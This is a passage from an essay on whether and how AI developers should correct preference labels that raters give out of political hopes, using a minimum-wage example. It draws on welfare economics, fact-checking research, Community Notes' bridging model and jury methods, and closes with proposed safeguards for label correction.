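Even if a developer asks about values and accuracy separately, a rater's values can still influence the answer about accuracy. In Liu and Ditto's research on capital punishment, essays about its morality changed what people believed about its effects.

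Finally, someone has to decide how to weight the dimensions. Suppose fact-checkers score B ahead of A by 1 for accuracy, and the panel scores A ahead by 0.4 for emphasis. A wins overall if accuracy gets less than 0.4 times the weight of emphasis. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal does not set this weight, and suggests asking again whether designers, evidence or a representative body should settle it. A developer who sets it privately could change more results than any detector does.

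### What economists say about overruling choices

Economists have argued for two decades over a similar problem. Behavioral research showed that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant to their interests, so economists could no longer assume that a choice reveals what is good for the person who made it.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, respond by overruling people's choices as little as possible. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but don't matter to a planner, such as which option is the default. Roughly, option A counts as better than option B only if the person never picks B when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person's choices conflict, the method doesn't rank the options, and the planner has to accept the ambiguity.

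One suggested way to identify ancillary conditions is to imagine somebody else choosing on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so color is a feature of the car. The moment when the person decides does not carry over to the other chooser, so it is an ancillary condition. For preference labels, the position of answers A and B on the screen is an ancillary condition, because a user will see only one answer. A's confident tone is part of the answer, so a preference for it still counts.

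This method keeps most motivated labels. If the hopeful rater picks A in every version of the task, A ranks higher, even if the choice is wishful. If the rater switches to B when the other party gets credit for the wage rise, and the developer treats that credit as ancillary, the pair is unranked, and the developer would leave it out of the training data rather than replace A with B. Since raters often contradict themselves, a strict reading could leave many pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel concede that widespread inconsistency can make choices nearly useless as a guide.

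They therefore allow an optional refinement that lets the planner disregard some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. A developer could use this refinement to exclude a label on a response with invented citations. It would less clearly justify excluding the hopeful rater's label, because nobody confused or manipulated that rater.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize a more ambitious approach: treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach models a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, without explaining how the agent inside thinks.

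One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug first and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. There may be no correct figure for an economist to recover.

This criticism applies to the approach of Horter and colleagues, who assume that raters have true preferences that bias can hide. It is strong when the developer wants to correct the evaluative component of a label. We can ask how much the hopeful rater would care about A's focus on low-paid workers if they had no hopes for the policy, but a person without those hopes might have no particular view, or might be too different from the rater to speak for them.

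The objection is much weaker for the factual component. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are fairly uncontroversially mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. An economist can rank the tariffs by price without a theory of the customer's inner self. Likewise, a developer can rank two answers by accuracy if good studies settle the question. The developer must still assume that the rater wants an accurate answer, just as the economist assumes that customers want to pay less, but the developer can check by asking the rater.

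Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *On the Econ within*, their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that he did not fully endorse the approach they had attributed to behavioral economists. More recently, *The Econ within or the Econ above* has argued that an economist can reconstruct preferences without supposing an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This could help with a rater who says that accuracy matters most, thinks B is more accurate and prefers A anyway. It would help less with the hopeful rater, who prefers A and sincerely believes it is the accurate one, because that rater's attitudes fit together well.

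### How much a corrector would have to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raised a more practical objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). Even if people have true preferences, planners rarely know enough to improve on their choices. They would have to know how strong each bias is, how it varies between people, how it interacts with other biases and what people already do to counteract it.

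All of these apply to label correction. The hopeful rater's pull of 1.2 log-odds toward A raised their chance of picking it from 35% to 65%. Suppose another supporter notices the same pull and deliberately offsets it. This rater picks A 35% of the time, which needs no correction. If a developer subtracts 1.2 from every supporter's log-odds, this rater's chance of picking A falls to 14%, so the correction penalizes them for trying to be fair.

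Opposing biases cause a similar problem. Suppose the hopeful rater also tends to favor longer answers, which pulls them toward B by 0.8. Together, the two biases leave a 45% chance of picking A. Removing only the effect of hope lowers that to 20%, which is further from 35% than 45% is, so a developer would have done better to leave this label unchanged.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when a robot's model of a person is wrong, the robot can do better by deferring to the person than by acting on its own estimate of what they want, and it proposes a method for choosing between the two. This suggests that developers should be more willing to correct labels where they can check their model of the raters against known answers, and should leave labels alone where they can't.

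Rizzo and Whitman's argument doesn't show that uncorrected labels are good, because a developer who knows little about raters' biases also doesn't know how much the uncorrected labels distort the reward model. The argument is strongest against corrections that depend on estimating raters' motives. It is weaker against having someone check the claims in A and B, because the checker doesn't need to know anything about the rater.

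### Whose good the correction serves

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that "we run the risk of paternalism" when a language model determines the truth despite people's explicit feedback, but say they reinterpret feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. They add that users may accept an assistant's answers with little questioning, so a bias useful to a person in a hurry could do harm once an assistant has learned it.

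The reply works well for the gambler's fallacy, where psychologists can show the error with arithmetic. Experiments on motivated reasoning don't give a developer comparable grounds for calling a particular person's political judgment irrational, such as support for the minimum wage. They usually show a difference between groups, and researchers still argue about how much of that difference comes from prior beliefs.

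Concern for users better justifies overriding a paid rater's label. Paternalism usually means overriding people's choices for their own good. A paid rater judges answers that strangers will read, so a developer who overrides the label is mainly protecting those strangers. The rater may still object that the data misrepresent them, but the developer has not interfered in their life. Users who give a thumbs-up in a chat, however, will get the answers themselves, so a company that discounts their votes as wishful thinking is deciding what is good for them.

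Infante and colleagues contrast a parent who limits a small child's chocolate with planners who claim to help people avoid mistakes. The parent overrides the child openly and doesn't pretend that the child secretly wants less chocolate. A developer could likewise say openly that it wants its assistant to be accurate even when users would rather hear something else. That is easier to defend than claiming that users who approved of the hopeful answer truly preferred the accurate one.

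In a 2026 study, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, Horter and the same three colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a machine to follow the intent behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, a post on her research, Horter gives the example of someone who asks a robot for a tomato when there are none in the house. The robot could ask whether a similar ingredient would do.

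This gives only limited support for correcting motivated labels. A person who asks for a missing tomato will readily admit the mistake and immediately sees what the robot brings, whereas the hopeful rater would defend their choice and usually never learns what the developer did with it. People might welcome help with mistakes but still resent a company that reinterprets their political views.

### Companies and governments as judges

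The developer usually decides which judgments count as distorted. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne reports that they chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Leaving the decision to the developer makes it clear who is responsible, but it also lets the company's own wishes pass into the labels unchecked.

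This could happen with political labels. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI's training documents told its "tutors", the workers who rate and write answers for the chatbot Grok, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A company may reasonably ask raters to look out for political bias, but instructions that name only one side's faults will produce one-sided corrections even if every rater follows them conscientiously. The instructions may also fail to achieve their aim, since Americans surveyed by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall still perceived Grok as left-leaning.

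A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts. The rules concern federal purchasing, so they don't prohibit companies from selling partisan models to the public.

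The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That wording would not clearly cover a detector that accidentally corrects opponents of the minimum wage more often than supporters. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and gives no comparable example from the right. A government has a stake in how it defines neutrality, and companies that depend on federal contracts have a reason to accept its definition. More usefully, the order lets developers comply partly through disclosure, for example by publishing a model's instructions and evaluations.

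### Experts and language models as judges

Professional fact-checkers know how to trace a claim to its source. Meta paid independent organizations to do this on Facebook for years, but in January 2025 it announced that it would end the program in the United States, and it did so that April. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, though his statement isn't evidence that they were. The decision shows that experts can lose their role, despite their expertise, once a powerful company or a large part of the public stops accepting them.

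Experts also disagree with one another. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. The correlation between one fact-checker's ratings and another's averaged 0.62. A developer who relied on a single expert would correct some labels toward that person's opinion. And expertise in economics doesn't qualify anyone to say how much an answer should emphasize low-paid workers.

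A language model is far cheaper and can apply the same test to millions of labels. Horter and colleagues expect models to recognize bias even where they fail to avoid it, because their training text includes descriptions of biases. But they also note that language models tend to adopt human biases during training. A model judging political labels has learned from the arguments of people on both sides, in whatever proportions they appeared. Earlier research also found that models react more strongly to party names than human coders do. A model can't be held responsible for its decisions, so the developer who chose it has to answer for them.

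### Raters as judges of their own labels

Asking raters to review their own labels avoids much of the charge of paternalism. Horter argues that discarding faulty feedback wastes a chance to learn what people want, and that a system that suspects an error can check with the user. When annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study reviewed their own labels, they withdrew some of them.

People may reject a fair correction because they still hope, or accept an unfair one. Wu's experiment showed that people will often defend a choice they never made. They may also agree to a correction they don't believe in, particularly if it comes from the company that pays them.

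### Juries balanced between the camps

A developer can instead give the decision to a group chosen for its makeup. In jury learning, which Coyne cites as an example of authority, Gordon and colleagues model how each annotator in a dataset would respond. Whoever deploys the system then decides which groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. This makes the choice explicit, but the developer still makes it. The jurors are also predictions, so a minimum wage supporter on such a jury can't hear new evidence and change their mind.

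Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans to judge the headlines and opening sentences of the same 207 articles. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Ordinary people can therefore do some of this work, at least for short news items. However, the participants did not have to read conflicting economic studies.

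A balanced panel may also not be representative. If 70% of the public supports the minimum wage, a panel split evenly between supporters and opponents gives each opponent more than twice the influence of each supporter. An even split may be a sensible way to reduce factual errors, but it is a poor basis for the kind of authority Coyne describes, which depends on the panel resembling the public.

Collective Constitutional AI moves public participation to an earlier stage. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an assistant, and Anthropic then trained a model on the result. People who vote on a general principle, such as giving balanced information, don't know which side it will favor in a particular dispute, so their hopes are less likely to influence their votes. But someone still has to apply the principle, and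 supporters and opponents of the wage rise could both endorse balance and then disagree about whether Response B is balanced.

### Rewarding agreement between camps

Community Notes, which Twitter began as Birdwatch in 2021, lets users of the platform (now X) write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Partisan rating is a serious problem for such a system. Allen, Martel and Rand found in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022) that participants were more likely to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful. The system therefore looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe the basic model in *Birdwatch* (2022):

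predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user)·f(note)

Here μ is the overall average, i(user) is how generously the user rates, and i(note) is how helpful the note seems apart from politics. The last term captures the effect of viewpoint and is high when the user and the note lean the same way. The system estimates f from patterns in the ratings, without labels for which side a user is on. It shows a note publicly only if i(note) is high enough.

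Suppose a developer used this model to rate the answers about the minimum wage, with a pool of 80 supporters and 20 opponents:

| | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | All raters | Approval apart from viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no jobs lost | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| B: mixed evidence | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A simple vote favors A, but the model attributes much of A's support to viewpoint and favors B. The last column is μ plus i(note), which leaves out differences in generosity and the adjustments that keep the real system's estimates small. The developer doesn't have to accuse anyone of wishful thinking or change any rating, and the result doesn't depend on which camp is larger.

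But agreement between camps doesn't show that a claim is true. Suppose a third answer correctly reports a study that found job losses, and 10% of supporters and 90% of opponents approve of it. Its approval apart from viewpoint is 50%, the same as A's. The method therefore can't distinguish a false claim that one camp wants to believe from a true claim that the other camp doesn't want to believe. It would also accept any false claim that both camps find appealing.

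X shows a user's note on a post to all users only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which users had written accurate notes. On 74% of them, X had not shown a note to all users. The center is an advocacy group that X had sued, and it decided for itself which posts were misleading. Still, one would expect this result when opponents must agree first. Agreement across camps is therefore a better test for the tone and emphasis of an answer than for a disputed fact.

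### Safeguards for a developer who corrects labels

Each of these judges has a weakness that another can partly make up for, so a developer has reason to divide the work among them. People who check facts shouldn't also decide what raters value, and whoever builds the detector shouldn't be the only one to test it.

A developer should ask raters to endorse a correction before attributing it to them. Raters could see both responses again with the factual verdict, then accept the change, refuse it, or say they had another reason for their original choice. To estimate how many people accept whatever correction they are shown, the developer should mix in sham corrections that reverse labels at random. If raters accept 70% of the real corrections and 60% of the sham ones, their acceptance is weak evidence that they endorse the real ones. Checking every label would cost too much, but a random sample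 from each camp would show whether raters think the corrected labels reflect their views.

If a rater refuses, the developer can keep the preference as given and still train the assistant on the fact-checkers' verdict, recorded separately. The developer needs the rater's permission to claim that the rater prefers Response B, but not to conclude that Response A overstates the evidence.

Before raters begin, the developer should publish the criteria, including which role raters have on each question, what counts as a distortion and who can overrule whom. Afterwards, it should report how many labels it changed and in which direction. The wording of questions can also help raters. Coyne suggests that asking whether an output is true "given what you know" calls for evidence, while addressing someone as a representative of the community calls for a decision. The developer could reasonably keep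 individual test items secret, because publishing everything would make it easier for organized raters to avoid detection.

Tests for symmetry, such as the paired cases about an imaginary city, are more convincing if supporters and opponents of the policy both help to write them and someone outside the developer runs them. The developer should commit in advance to a limit on how much more often the detector may wrongly flag one side's labels than the other's, and stop correcting labels if the detector exceeds it. Otherwise the developer will be tempted to explain away a gap that favors the side its staff prefer.

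Lastly, the developer should keep every original label and store beside it the corrected version, the reason for the change and the version of the detector. Evidence on contested questions changes, and Lise and Nath were still revising their study of the Minneapolis wage rise in November 2025. A developer who has overwritten the labels can't undo a correction that later research shows to be wrong. Keeping these records also creates a risk, because they link people to their politics and to a judgment that they reasoned badly. Raters should know that the records exist, and the developer should store raters' names separately and restrict who can connect them to the records.
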